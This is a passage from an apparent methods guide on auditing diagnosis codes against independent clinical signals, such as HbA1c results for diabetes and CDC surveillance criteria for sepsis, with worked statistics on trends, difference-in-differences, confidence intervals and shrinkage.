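Correction also adds uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error comes from the validation study, which estimated specificity from only 32 people without HIV. A code rate corrected using an audit of a few dozen charts would be about as uncertain.

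### Why trends often tell more than levels

A gap in a single year may only reflect the threshold the auditor chose for an abnormal result. If that threshold stays the same from year to year, it can't by itself explain why the gap grows.

Rhee, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, followed patients with suspected infection at two Boston hospitals from 2005 to 2013, before current AI tools. Admissions with a code for acute kidney failure rose from 322 to 547 per 10,000, while admissions that met a fixed laboratory definition fell from 354 to 260. The laboratory definition was based on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The ratio of coded to laboratory-defined cases rose from 0.91 to 2.10.

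In 2005, the totals of coded and laboratory-defined cases were close enough to look reassuring, although the codes captured only 59.3% of laboratory-defined cases and only 65.2% of coded patients met the laboratory definition. By 2013, the codes captured 87.5% of laboratory-defined cases, but only 41.5% of coded patients met the definition. Rhee and colleagues chose a strict definition, so many of the other coded patients may have had milder kidney injury. A strict definition would lower the share of coded patients who met it in every year, but it would not explain why that share fell. The fall fits better with their finding that coded patients had progressively smaller rises in creatinine. Laboratory-defined cases dropped, but the trend was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that coded cases rose steeply and laboratory-defined cases did not.

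The hypothetical network can be tested in the same way. Suppose the laboratory rule misses one in 20 patients who have the disease and never flags a healthy one, and coders catch the missed patients as often as they catch the others. About 221 of the 300 code-only patients before deployment would then be genuine cases. After deployment, the same miss rate would account for only about 237 of the 1,000. The rule would have to miss 18% of cases to explain all 1,000, compared with 7% to explain all 300 the year before. The auditor can look for a reason the signal might have deteriorated that much, such as doctors ordering fewer tests.

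### Sites without the tool

Coding might have changed anyway, for instance because of a new payment rule. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the change at sites without the tool from the change at sites with it. For ratios, it is convenient to work in logarithms, because subtracting logs is the same as dividing and a doubling then counts as much as a halving. If *R* is the ratio of coded to signal-defined prevalence, the calculation is

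(log *R*<sub>tool, after</sub> − log *R*<sub>tool, before</sub>) − (log *R*<sub>no tool, after</sub> − log *R*<sub>no tool, before</sub>).

Suppose a second network of 50,000 adults never installed the tool. In the first year, 4,250 of its patients had both the code and the signal, 300 had only the code, and 750 had only the signal. In the second year, the counts were 4,400, 350 and 700. Its ratio rose from 0.91 to 0.93, an increase of 2.3%, compared with 19.8% in the network with the tool. The difference in natural logs is 0.181 − 0.023 = 0.158, which is a factor of 1.17. Coded prevalence relative to the signal was therefore 17% higher in the network with the tool than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the second network.

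Whether the tool caused that 17% depends on what would have happened without it. *Guide to recent advances in difference-in-differences methodology for population health studies* (Sutton, Francetic and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for inferring this from a comparison group. The main one is parallel trends, which means both groups would have changed alike if neither had adopted the tool. The groups must also be reasonably similar, adopters must not change their behaviour in advance, and the tool must not affect the comparison group. A coding drive in the months before launch would violate the condition on advance changes, and coders who work for both networks could bring new habits to the comparison group.

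Trends that are parallel on a log scale may not be parallel in plain numbers. If one ratio goes from 0.60 to 0.66 and another from 0.90 to 0.99, both rise by 10%, so they are parallel in logs, but the first rises by 0.06 and the second by 0.09. The analyst should choose the scale in advance and check that the two groups moved together on it in earlier years. *Estimating the causal effect of a quality assurance program*, a study of German hospitals, made this check on another logarithmic scale, the log of the odds, and found roughly parallel trends before the programme began.

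Clinics often get a tool at different times. Sutton and colleagues warn that common regression methods may then compare clinics that get the tool later with clinics that already have it. If the effect grows over time or differs between clinics, the combined estimate can have the wrong sign. A safer method compares each wave of adopters only with clinics that don't have the tool yet or never get it, and averages the results with stated weights.

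Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) used difference-in-differences to study AI scribes in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*. They compared 698 doctors at a Californian health system who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't. Adopters billed 1.81 more relative value units a week, the units Medicare uses to price doctors' work, and insurers did not deny more of their claims. Billing in the two groups had moved in parallel beforehand, and the large group of non-adopters reduces the problem of doctors adopting at different times. But the doctors chose whether to adopt, and the study had no independent signal. Part of the increase came from seeing more patients. Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether the rest reflects extra care, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for more than the care justified).

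### Confidence intervals and small sites

Even with perfect records, the counts would vary by chance from year to year. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of values compatible with that variation. For shares such as the capture rate, the FDA uses the score interval in its examples, which works well even with small counts. The confidence interval for the network's code-only share is 6.0% to 7.4% before deployment and 17.2% to 19.2% after.

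The ratio needs a formula that allows for the same patients appearing in both its top and bottom lines. The standard error of log *R* is

√[(*b* + *c*) / ((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*))],

which reproduces the worked example in Hirji and Fagerland (2011), *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*. For the network it gives intervals of 0.89 to 0.91 before deployment and 1.06 to 1.09 after. An analyst who treated the coded and signal-identified patients as two separate samples would get a first-year interval nearly three times as wide.

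To compare two independent risk estimates, *Epidemiology of Rounding Error* squares their standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. Extending this method to the four ratios in the difference-in-differences calculation gives an interval of 1.14 to 1.20 around the factor of 1.17. This interval is only approximate because most patients appear in both years, so the ratios are not fully independent. It may also be too narrow, because patients of the same doctor share that doctor's coding habits. A bootstrap that repeatedly resamples whole clinics would account for both problems.

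At a single clinic, chance can hide a change of this size. If a clinic with 500 adults had four counts that were each a hundredth of the network's, its ratio would also rise by 20%, but the standard error would be ten times larger, and the interval for the change would run from a 2% fall to a 47% rise. That interval includes no change, even though the clinic has the same problem as the network.

Ranking small sites is just as risky. *Concordance studies between hospital discharge data and medical records* checked a week's discharges from four Irish hospitals in 2010 for patients whose laboratory records showed diabetes. One hospital had coded diabetes for 15 of its 25 such patients, and two others had each coded it for 11 of 13. The capture rates were 60% and 85%, but their score intervals, 41% to 77% and 58% to 96%, overlap.

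In *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage*, Chang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ranked 427 Medicare Advantage contracts nationwide by coding intensity, using 2019 data on people who had just switched from traditional Medicare. Half of the contracts had 49 or fewer such people. The researchers compared contracts only within the same local market and pulled each contract's diagnosis rates towards the market average, a technique called shrinkage. They then repeated the ranking on 1,000 resampled datasets to see how much each contract's position moved.

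A simple version of shrinkage gives a site's own result a weight of *m* / (*m* + *k*) and the network average the remaining weight. Here *m* is the site's number of signal-identified patients, and *k* is a constant that the analyst estimates from how much sites really differ. With *k* = 100 and a network capture rate of 84%, a clinic that captured 60% of 20 patients would get an adjusted rate of 80%, while one that captured 60% of 500 would get 64%. This prevents tiny clinics from filling both ends of a ranking by luck, but it also hides poor coding at a small clinic. Combining several quarters of data gives the clinic's own results more weight but delays detection of problems.

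## Coded diabetes against HbA1c results

Diabetes suits a discordance check better than most diagnoses because doctors define it largely by blood results, which laboratories store as numbers. It is also common enough that all but the smallest clinics have enough patients for a usable count. The hard part is turning a rule for diagnosing individual patients into one that an auditor can run on a whole network.

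### What HbA1c measures

HbA1c, also written A1C, is the percentage of haemoglobin in red blood cells that has glucose attached. Red cells live for about 120 days, so the test reflects average blood glucose over the past two or three months, with recent weeks counting most. A large meal or a stressful morning hardly affects it, and the patient doesn't need to fast.

The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) sets the diagnostic threshold for HbA1c at 6.5% (48 mmol/mol). Doctors can also diagnose diabetes from a blood glucose reading of at least 126 mg/dL (7.0 mmol/L) after an eight-hour fast, or at least 200 mg/dL (11.1 mmol/L) two hours after a measured dose of sugar. A reading of 200 mg/dL or more at a random time of day counts only if the patient has classic symptoms, such as great thirst and weight loss, or is in a hyperglycaemic crisis.

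Without such symptoms or a crisis, the doctor needs two abnormal results to diagnose diabetes, either from the same test on two occasions or from two different tests. For example, an HbA1c of 7.0% followed by one of 6.8% confirms diabetes. If HbA1c is raised but fasting glucose is normal, the doctor repeats the HbA1c, and a second raised result confirms diabetes even if the glucose stays normal.

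Still, a single raised result is usually right. *The impact of population-level HbA1c screening on reducing diabetes diagnostic delay* followed 1,703 people in UK Biobank, a British research cohort, who had an HbA1c of 6.5% or more but no diabetes diagnosis when they enrolled. Over about seven years, 88% were diagnosed. But 7% had a later result below the threshold before any diagnosis, and an auditor relying on the first test would have counted them as missed cases.

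### Building the signal

A routine check should therefore count a patient as having diabetes only if they have two abnormal results, either two HbA1c values on different days or one HbA1c and one fasting glucose. Random glucose is best left out, because steroids and acute illness can raise it in people without diabetes. Patients with one raised result and no second test should be counted separately. Zheng, De Oliveira Bernardo and colleagues (2022), in *Diabetes Mellitus Diagnosis and Screening in Australian General Practice*, classed such patients as "insufficient data" if they had no diagnosis and no diabetes drug.

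The two-result rule also partly protects against a coding tool that reads the laboratory data. If the tool proposes the code after one raised HbA1c, the patients it labels too early will lack a confirmed signal until someone repeats the test.

The time window is harder to choose, because treatment can bring HbA1c below the diabetic range. A patient whose HbA1c has stayed at 6.2% on tablets since 2019 has no recent result in that range, so a one-year window would class her as code-only even though her diagnosis is sound. Searching everything on file would avoid that problem, but the window has to stay the same length, and it would grow each year as electronic files get longer. A fixed look-back of about five years is a reasonable compromise.

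Published definitions of diabetes differ on whether a prescription for a glucose-lowering drug is sufficient evidence. Zheng and colleagues accepted a prescription alone, except for metformin in women with polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder that doctors also treat with metformin. The 2024 version of *Glycemic Status Assessment for Patients With Diabetes*, part of the HEDIS quality measures that American health plans report, requires either two diagnoses on different dates or one diagnosis plus a dispensed diabetes drug, all within two years. Before that version, a drug alone was sufficient, but metformin didn't count because of its other uses, according to the *Summary* by Cotiviti, a company that sells software to health plans. The Oregon Health Authority's *Draft Glycemic Status Assessment for Patients with Diabetes* (2025) keeps the newer rule for 2026.

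The HEDIS rule makes sense for measuring the care of known patients, but it is unsuitable as an auditor's signal because it requires a diagnosis code and so excludes patients who have the signal but no code. HEDIS also scores plans on HbA1c results, so HbA1c can serve as an independent signal for how many people have the diabetes code but not for how well a plan controls their glucose.

*Standardizing EHR Research Queries Across Health Systems* (Healthcare Innovation, 2013) reported that when Duke University researchers applied seven definitions of diabetes to the university's own records, each definition selected a different group of patients. Spratt, Pereira and colleagues later tested eight definitions on 173,503 Duke patients seen between 2007 and 2011 (*Assessing electronic health record phenotypes against gold-standard diagnostic criteria for diabetes mellitus*, 2017). Thirteen per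 cent of the patients met at least one definition. Clinical experts checked a sample of charts against the American Diabetes Association's criteria, and the definitions' sensitivity ranged from 62% to 94%. On the same patients, the most sensitive definition would find about 50% more true cases than the least sensitive.

Specificity ranged from 95% to 99%. If one person in ten has diabetes, there would be 45 false cases per 1,000 people at 95% specificity and nine at 99%.

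In more recent work from Indiana, *Equivalence of Type 2 Diabetes Prevalence Estimates* (Wandai, 2025) found that a definition based on codes alone and one that also used laboratory results and drugs gave statistically equivalent prevalence. Either definition will do for a public health department that wants a total. The finding contradicts the previous point less than it first seems to, because matching totals don't show an auditor which patients have the disease.

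### Raised results without a code

A patient whose HbA1c results indicate diabetes but who has no diabetes code may have a diagnosis that nobody coded, which is a clerical problem, or undiagnosed diabetes, which can harm the patient.

Missing codes seem to be more common than missed diagnoses. In a study published in 2014, long before current coding tools, researchers searched 11.5 million American primary care records. Of the 1.11 million that indicated diagnosed diabetes, only 61.9% contained a diagnosis code, leaving about 423,000 without one. Among the remaining 10.4 million patients, about 40,000 had at least two abnormal glucose results and another 23,000 had at least one HbA1c of 6.5% or more. Uncoded diagnoses therefore outnumbered apparent missed ones by more than six to one, though the researchers could find missed diagnoses only in patients whose doctors had tested them. Patients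 with uncoded diabetes also received worse care on the study's quality indicators than patients with the code.

Doctors often record diagnoses as ordinary text instead of codes. *Undercounting diagnoses in Australian general practice* examined the records of 456,125 patients between 2021 and 2022 and found that 26.4% of diagnoses of six chronic diseases, including type 2 diabetes, had no code. Zheng and colleagues, who also used Australian general practice records, searched the text fields for abbreviations and misspellings as well as standard terms, so they counted typed diagnoses as recorded. This helps to explain why they found unrecorded diabetes or prediabetes in only 0.3% of 1.5 million adults. A check that used codes alone would have reported a much larger gap in the same clinics.

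Missed and late diagnoses are harder to count. *Prevalence and predictors of delayed clinical diagnosis of Type 2 diabetes* (Gopalan, Mishra and colleagues, 2018) followed 18,356 adults at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, who had a first HbA1c of 6.5% or more in 2014 or 2015. A year later, 30.2% still had no diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, probably mostly because their results were close to the threshold. The odds of remaining undiagnosed were about six times as high for people with results between 6.5% and 7.0% as for those between 7.0% and 8.0%. The odds were also somewhat higher for people over 70 and for those with an earlier diagnosis of prediabetes.

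Some of these doctors may have been waiting for a second test, and some patients would have scored below the diabetes threshold on it, so 30.2% is too high an estimate of missed diabetes. But the delay was not harmless for everyone. After adjustment for age, race and HbA1c, undiagnosed patients had 94% lower odds of starting metformin. In the UK Biobank cohort, half of undiagnosed people waited more than 2.2 years for a diagnosis. A tool that shortened such delays would shrink the signal-only group.

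The best recent evidence comes from a Spanish study, *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* (Gómez-Coronado-Martín, Chacón-García and colleagues, 2026). It sampled 1,568 of 4.7 million admissions between 2016 and 2025, half with the type 2 diabetes code and half without. Two reviewers who didn't know which admissions were coded applied the American Diabetes Association's laboratory criteria to each patient's record. The code captured 79.3% of admissions that met the criteria (confidence interval 72.4% to 86.2%), and 94.2% of coded admissions met them. The code appeared on 19.5% of admissions, against an estimated true figure of 23.2%, and was missing from about 226,000 admissions over the decade that should have had it.

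Between the first and second halves of the period, the estimated capture rate rose by ten percentage points while the share of coded admissions that met the criteria stayed at 94%. The rise could be chance, since its confidence interval just includes zero. But an auditor would hope to find this pattern after a hospital installs a coding tool, because more of the true cases are coded without an increase in the share of false ones.

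No published study seems to compare AI-assisted diabetes codes with HbA1c results. The nearest work, some of it years old, concerns software that searches for missing diagnoses. *Web-based Real-Time Case Finding for the Population Health Management* used language-processing software on records in Maine, where diabetes prevalence in 2014 was 7.8% but only 6.8% by codes. *A data and knowledge cross-level fusion-driven learning framework for detecting missing diagnosis* tested a newer system on records from six Chinese hospitals. It flagged 37.8% of them as lacking some diagnosis, and 9.0% would have moved to a different payment category. These figures are the model's predictions across all diseases, so they show how much money such a tool can shift but not how many patients were ill.

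How developers train the tool also matters. In *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), models trained on recorded diagnoses found fewer people with diabetes than models trained on measurements. With one common method, the figures among people not taking diabetes medication were 15.8 and 20.9 per 1,000. A tool trained on past codes will tend to miss the kinds of patients that doctors and coders missed, and a signal-only count is meant to find those patients.

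### A code without raised results

Many code-only patients do have diabetes, although they are the ones an insurer is likely to suspect. In Madrid, 38 of the 787 coded admissions did not meet the laboratory criteria. Reviewers found that 12 of these patients had high glucose during steroid treatment or acute illness, and nine had prediabetes. Seven took glucose-lowering drugs but had no qualifying result on file. Four had an autoimmune form of diabetes, so the code was wrong only about the type. The remaining six had no laboratory values in the diabetic range.

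The reviewers accepted qualifying results from any point in the electronic record, so well-controlled patients with old raised results are not among the 38. A check that used only the current year's HbA1c would have added many of them. The code-only share also varied by hospital, from 2.0% in one group to 9.2% in the large teaching hospitals, and the study could not establish why. A network comparing a teaching hospital that uses a tool with a small hospital that doesn't could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the software.

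Recovery is another cause of mismatches between diabetes codes and HbA1c results. *Phenotype execution and modeling architecture to support disease surveillance* describes a doctor's review of 100 patients whom a code-based definition had identified as diabetic in one English practice. Four were misclassified. Two had the wrong type of diabetes on record, one no longer had the disease but nobody had updated the code, and one was in remission, recorded with a code that the definition didn't recognise.

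An auditor can separate most of these patients without opening a chart, by looking first at results from before the window and then at what pharmacies dispensed. Suppose the diagnosis in the earlier hypothetical network was diabetes. It had 300 code-only patients in the year before the tool and 1,000 in the year after, and they might divide like this:

| Code-only patients | Before | After | Likely explanation |
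|---|---|---|---|
| Two raised results before the window | 130 | 210 | Diabetes, now well controlled or in remission |
| No raised results on file, but insulin or a sulfonylurea dispensed | 80 | 110 | Diabetes diagnosed elsewhere |
| Only metformin, a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor dispensed | 30 | 230 | Unclear |
| No HbA1c on file and no drugs | 40 | 90 | Unclear; the patient needs a test |
| Only normal HbA1c results and no drugs | 20 | 360 | Code probably wrong |

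An auditor can skip the first two groups, which account for 110 of the 700 extra patients. The auditor should start with the last group's charts because that group grew eighteenfold. The auditor should then review the 230 patients on drugs with several uses, because a tool that reads the medication list may have inferred diabetes from the prescription.

### Why the drugs don't prove diabetes

Sulfonylurea prescriptions are good supporting evidence of diabetes because doctors prescribe these drugs for little else. Long-term insulin use is too, although hospitals also give insulin briefly to patients whose glucose has risen during an illness. Metformin is weaker evidence because doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome and sometimes to prevent diabetes in people with prediabetes.

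A prescription for a GLP-1 drug such as semaglutide used to be decent evidence of diabetes, but doctors now prescribe these drugs widely for weight loss. *Incidence of GLP‐1 receptor agonist use by women of reproductive age* followed 1.6 million women aged 18 to 49 in Australian general practice. Of the 6,954 who received a first prescription in 2022, 90.5% had no diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. Some may have had undiagnosed diabetes, but far fewer than nine in ten. The share without a diagnosis would be lower in older patients and in countries that restrict the drugs to diabetes.

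SGLT2 inhibitors are also no longer used only for diabetes. *Economic burden of type 2 diabetes management in France* notes that the French health system now pays for them in chronic heart failure and kidney failure. An auditor who kept an old drug-based definition would mistakenly count more people as diabetic with each new use of these medicines. If a coding tool relied on the same prescriptions, coded prevalence would rise along with the auditor's estimate, and the check would not reveal the error.

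The HEDIS rule can also misclassify people who take diabetes drugs for weight loss. If a woman takes semaglutide to lose weight and receives one mistaken diabetes code, the code and the drug together place her in the measure. Her normal HbA1c result then counts as excellent control, but if she has no test, she counts as a failure. The plan therefore benefits only if she is tested, even though there was no reason to doubt that her level was normal.

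### When HbA1c misleads

Anything that changes how long red cells last will change HbA1c even if glucose stays the same. Cells that die early have had less time to collect glucose, so the result comes out too low. The American Diabetes Association lists anaemia, blood loss, transfusion, dialysis, cirrhosis, HIV and treatment with erythropoietin, which stimulates red cell production, among the conditions that can distort the test. Pregnancy also alters HbA1c. Inherited variants of haemoglobin, such as sickle cell trait, interfere with some laboratory methods but not others. The association recommends using blood glucose to diagnose patients whose HbA1c is unreliable.

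A gene variant carried by about 11% of Black Americans could make a check unfair as well as inaccurate. The variant, in the gene for an enzyme called G6PD, lowers HbA1c by around 0.8 percentage points in men who have it and 0.7 in women with two copies. A man whose HbA1c would otherwise be 7.0% would get a result of 6.2%, below the threshold. If his doctor correctly diagnosed diabetes from his blood glucose, a check based only on HbA1c would classify him as code-only. Like dialysis units and HIV clinics, clinics with many Black patients could then appear to be over-coding when they were not.

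HbA1c also finds fewer cases than glucose tests in the general population. *The Role of Hemoglobin A1C in Diabetes Screening and Diabetic Retinopathy* used American survey data on 10,416 adults with no history of diabetes. Glucose tests, including the two-hour test, identified diabetes in 5.7% of them, and HbA1c in 1.75%. The HbA1c threshold identified only about a quarter of the people the glucose tests did. The tests measure different things, so HbA1c isn't necessarily wrong about the rest, but a doctor who relied on glucose would have good grounds for many diabetes codes that HbA1c results would not support.

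### A pairing for routine use

For most clinic networks, the following version is practical:

1. Count adults who have a type 1 or type 2 diabetes code from a clinic visit or hospital stay in the reporting year. Combine the two types, because a mistake about type is not a false case of diabetes. Ignore codes on laboratory claims, as HEDIS does, since a doctor may have entered the diagnosis only as the reason for a test.
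2. Count a patient as having the signal after two HbA1c results of 6.5% or more on different days, or one such result and a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or more, within the five years to the end of the reporting year. Take the results directly from the laboratory.
3. Leave out pregnant patients. For those with a condition that distorts HbA1c, require two abnormal fasting glucose results instead, and report them separately.
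4. Keep single raised results apart and send them to the patients' doctors for a repeat test.
5. Sort the code-only patients by older results and dispensed drugs, as in the table. Report how many have only normal results and no drugs, along with the capture rate and the share of adults with any HbA1c test.

The share of patients tested has to accompany the other figures because people without a test cannot have the signal. Zheng and colleagues found that only 55% of Australian patients at high risk of diabetes had any glucose test in three years. According to Wandai, 4.5% of American adults had undiagnosed diabetes between 2021 and 2023, and another 11.3% had a diagnosis. Many of the undiagnosed would count as correctly uncoded. If a tool prompts doctors to test more of them, signal-defined prevalence will rise because testing finds more cases, and readers will be able to see the increase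 in testing from the share tested.

The pairing would also miss errors by a tool that codes only patients with two raised results, if some of those patients have a falsely high HbA1c. It would leave some patients who do have diabetes in the unclear groups, especially those diagnosed more than five years ago at another clinic who take only metformin. It cannot test codes for the complications of diabetes, such as kidney or eye disease, because these depend on urine tests, eye examinations and a doctor's judgement about the cause.

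## Coded sepsis against clinical criteria

An auditor can check a diabetes code against a laboratory value, but the *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) explains that no test confirms sepsis. The CDC defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. A doctor has to judge whether the patient has an infection, whether an organ is failing and whether the infection caused the organ failure.

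### Competing definitions

Doctors have also redefined sepsis. A 1991 conference defined it as an infection plus signs of inflammation throughout the body, and a 2001 revision, Sepsis-2, expanded the criteria. Guidelines from Partners Healthcare (2018), a Boston hospital group, list the signs Medicare still uses in one of its quality measures: a temperature above 38.3°C or below 36.0°C, a heart rate above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute, and an abnormal white cell count. Any two are enough. Doctors called it "severe sepsis" if an organ was also failing.

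Sepsis-3, published in 2016, dropped the milder category. It requires a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades how badly six organ systems are failing. A woman with pneumonia, a temperature of 38.5°C and a heart rate of 100 therefore has sepsis under the older definitions, but not under Sepsis-3 if her organs are working normally. Even "severe sepsis" was loosely defined, and *Descriptors of Sepsis Using the Sepsis-3 Criteria* notes that vague criteria for organ dysfunction led to reported rates of illness and death that varied three- to tenfold.

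Insurers usually pay hospitals more for a stay coded as sepsis than for one coded as a simple infection, so the definition of sepsis affects their costs. *Medicare Inpatient Hospital Billing for Sepsis* (HHS-OIG, 2024), a notice from the federal health department's inspector general, raises the concern that hospitals may be taking advantage of the broader definition, which Medicare and CDC still recognise. The inspector general is using 2023 claims to estimate what that definition costs Medicare. In April 2026, Anishchenko and Murphy's *HHS's Increasing Focus on Sepsis* still described the study as forthcoming. *Revisiting Sepsis*, from the billing trade publication RACmonitor, cites a rise of nearly 40% in hospital stays attributed to sepsis between 2016 and 2021, and describes better detection as hard to distinguish from over-reporting.

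An insurer that applies Sepsis-3 can reject a claim that the hospital coded correctly under the older definition. An auditor can make the same mistake, so they should check which definition the hospital used before calling a code unsupported.

### The Adult Sepsis Event

CDC uses a definition called the Adult Sepsis Event to count cases consistently. Software can apply it to electronic records without using doctors' notes. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) set out the criteria and tested them. Chanu Rhee, a Boston intensive care doctor, led several of the studies in this section, so much of the evidence comes from one research group.

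A patient must meet both infection criteria and at least one of the six organ criteria:

| Criterion | What the record must show |
|---|---|
| Infection: blood culture | Staff took blood to test for microbes, whatever the result |
| Infection: antibiotics | At least four days of new antibiotics, starting within two days of the culture, with at least one given into a vein |
| Organ: circulation | Staff started a vasopressor, a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure |
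| Organ: breathing | Staff started mechanical ventilation |
| Organ: kidneys | Creatinine doubled, or estimated kidney filtration fell by at least half |
| Organ: liver | Bilirubin reached 2.0 mg/dL or more and at least doubled |
| Organ: clotting | Platelets fell by at least half, to below 100,000 per microlitre |
| Organ: lactate | Lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen, reached 2.0 mmol/L or more |

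The organ problem must occur within two days before or after the blood culture. An antibiotic is "new" if the patient did not receive it in the previous two days. The four-day rule excludes many patients whose doctors gave antibiotics as a precaution and stopped when the cultures came back negative. Patients who die, enter hospice care or move to another acute hospital before the four days are up can qualify with fewer days of antibiotics.

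For an infection present on arrival, the baseline for the blood tests is the patient's best result from the whole stay. Suppose a man arrives with a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL, receives a blood culture and five days of intravenous antibiotics, and goes home with a creatinine of 0.9. He meets the kidney criterion because 2.1 is more than twice his best value, even though his creatinine only fell in hospital.

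One diagnosis code affects the result. The kidney criterion excludes patients coded with end-stage kidney disease because their creatinine is always high, so a coding tool could shift the count slightly by adding or removing that code.

To test the criteria, doctors reviewed 510 records without knowing which patients had met the criteria or had sepsis codes. The criteria identified 69.7% of the patients who had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 standard, and 70.4% of the patients they identified had sepsis. Codes for severe sepsis or septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure) identified only 32.3%, though 75.2% of the coded patients had sepsis. Most of the criteria's false positives were patients whose doctors had suspected an infection that the reviewers decided was absent, or whose organ problems were too mild for Sepsis-3. Most of the missed patients had low oxygen but did not need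 a ventilator, and none died.

A patient who has a sepsis code but doesn't meet the clinical criteria may therefore have real but milder sepsis. In a separate comparison, Rhee found that the Adult Sepsis Event's organ criteria select a smaller, sicker group than the full SOFA score does, with mortality of 17.1% versus 14.4%.

### Codes rose faster than clinical cases

All three main comparisons of sepsis codes with clinical data use records from before current AI tools. The earliest, *Comparison of trends in sepsis incidence and coding* (2014), covered two academic hospitals from 2003 to 2012 and counted sepsis from claims in five ways. The increases ranged from 54%, based on codes for microbes or infection in the blood, to 706%, based only on the explicit codes for severe sepsis and septic shock. Over the same period, admissions with a positive blood culture fell by 17%, while those that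 also had a vasopressor or a build-up of lactic acid did not change significantly.

Among admissions for septicaemia, an older term for blood infection, the share with a positive blood culture fell from 50% to 30%. This fall doesn't by itself show that more of the codes were false, because most patients with sepsis never have a positive culture. In the 2017 study by Rhee and colleagues, only 17% of patients who met the clinical criteria had one. Positive cultures are useful for checking whether serious blood infections became more common, but a negative culture is weak evidence against an individual code.

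*Objective Sepsis Surveillance Using Electronic Clinical Data* (Rhee, Kadri and colleagues, 2016) helps explain the 706% increase. At two Boston hospitals over the same decade, explicit codes rose from 21 to 160 per 10,000 admissions. Admissions that met an early version of the clinical criteria went from 709 to 757 per 10,000, a change that could be due to chance. Even after their rise, explicit codes appeared only about a fifth as often as clinically defined sepsis. A percentage increase can be very large simply because hospitals had rarely used the code before.

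Doctors who could not see the codes also reviewed charts. The explicit codes captured 9.4% of true severe sepsis cases in 2003–2009 and 26.1% in 2012, when 96% of patients with those codes had the condition. A broader method, which mainly looked for any infection code together with any organ dysfunction code, was right only about 55% of the time, but that share did not fall either. At these hospitals, most of the new explicit codes were probably correct, and the gap between codes and clinical data grew mainly because coders had been missing many cases.

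The much larger 2017 study covered 2.9 million adults at 409 hospitals in 2014, of whom 6.0% met the clinical criteria. Its trends from 2009 to 2014 come from a smaller group of hospitals with older records, at least 84 in each year. Clinically defined sepsis rose by 0.6% a year, with a confidence interval from a 2.3% fall to a 3.5% rise, while sepsis identified by the explicit codes rose by 10.3% a year. Compounded over five years, these rates give increases of about 3% and 63%.

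More complete coding explains only part of the difference. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, the share with an explicit code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%, which would increase the number of coded patients in that group by roughly a quarter. Since coded sepsis rose by about 63% overall, the number of coded patients who did not meet the criteria must have grown faster. It is unclear how many of them had milder sepsis and how many had no sepsis.

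### Hospitals change places

Differences in coding between hospitals can be as misleading as changes in coding over time. Rhee, Jentzsch and colleagues, in *Variation in identifying sepsis and organ dysfunction* (2019), compared claims with clinical data for 4.3 million adult hospital encounters at 193 American hospitals in 2013 and 2014. The share of clinically identified sepsis cases that also appeared in claims ranged from 5% to 54% across hospitals, with a median of 30%.

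Across hospitals, the correlation between coded and clinically defined sepsis rates was 0.64, so the variation in one rate accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. For sepsis mortality, the correlation was 0.61. Of the hospitals in the quarter with the lowest sepsis mortality according to claims, 46% moved to a higher-mortality quarter when the researchers used clinical data. About 75% would have moved if the two rankings had been unrelated, so claims carry some information about mortality, but not enough to justify rewarding hospitals for being in the best quarter.

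The researchers adjusted for random variation, so small numbers are not the main explanation. Hospitals also differ in how readily their doctors order cultures and lactate tests, so coding is not the only explanation. A German study, *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, likewise concluded that coding varied too much between hospitals for claims data to allow a fair comparison of their sepsis care.

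### Why mortality appears to fall

When a hospital starts to code milder cases, its sepsis mortality falls even if nobody's treatment improves. Let *w* be the share of coded patients who have milder sepsis, and let *m*<sub>s</sub> and *m*<sub>m</sub> be the death rates for severe and milder sepsis. Mortality among coded patients is then

(1 − *w*)*m*<sub>s</sub> + *w m*<sub>m</sub>.

Suppose a hospital treats 400 patients with severe sepsis, of whom 30% die, 600 with milder sepsis, of whom 5% die, and 5,000 with an infection but no sepsis, of whom 1% die. In the first year, it codes sepsis only in the severe cases, so coded mortality is 30%. In the second year, it treats identical patients but also codes 400 of the milder cases, and coded mortality falls to 17.5%. Mortality among infected patients without a sepsis code also falls, from 1.4% to 1.2%, because the 400 patients who left that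 group were sicker than most who stayed. Both groups appear to do better, but 200 patients die in each year. The new codes are all correct, so a chart audit would find no errors in them.

In the Boston data, mortality between 2003 and 2012 fell from 17.6% to 12.6% among patients identified by the broader claims method and from 50.0% to 32.2% among those with explicit codes. Among patients who met the clinical criteria, it fell only from 15.8% to 14.2%. Most of the decline in the claims data was not a real improvement, though some of it probably was.

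In the national data, Rhee and colleagues found a second distortion, which also affected the clinical criteria. Among patients who met those criteria, deaths in hospital fell by 3.3% a year, while discharges to hospice rose by 6.3% a year. The combined rate of death or discharge to hospice did not change significantly, so some patients were dying elsewhere rather than surviving.

The combined rate is a reasonable substitute for following every patient after discharge. Prescott (2025), in *Concordance of 30-Day Mortality and In-Hospital Mortality or Hospice Discharge after Sepsis*, studied 37,200 patients at 67 Michigan hospitals. Of these, 19.1% died in hospital or left for hospice, and 19.3% died within 30 days of admission. The two groups differ, since about a quarter of the hospice patients were still alive after 90 days.

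### Alerts can change the signal

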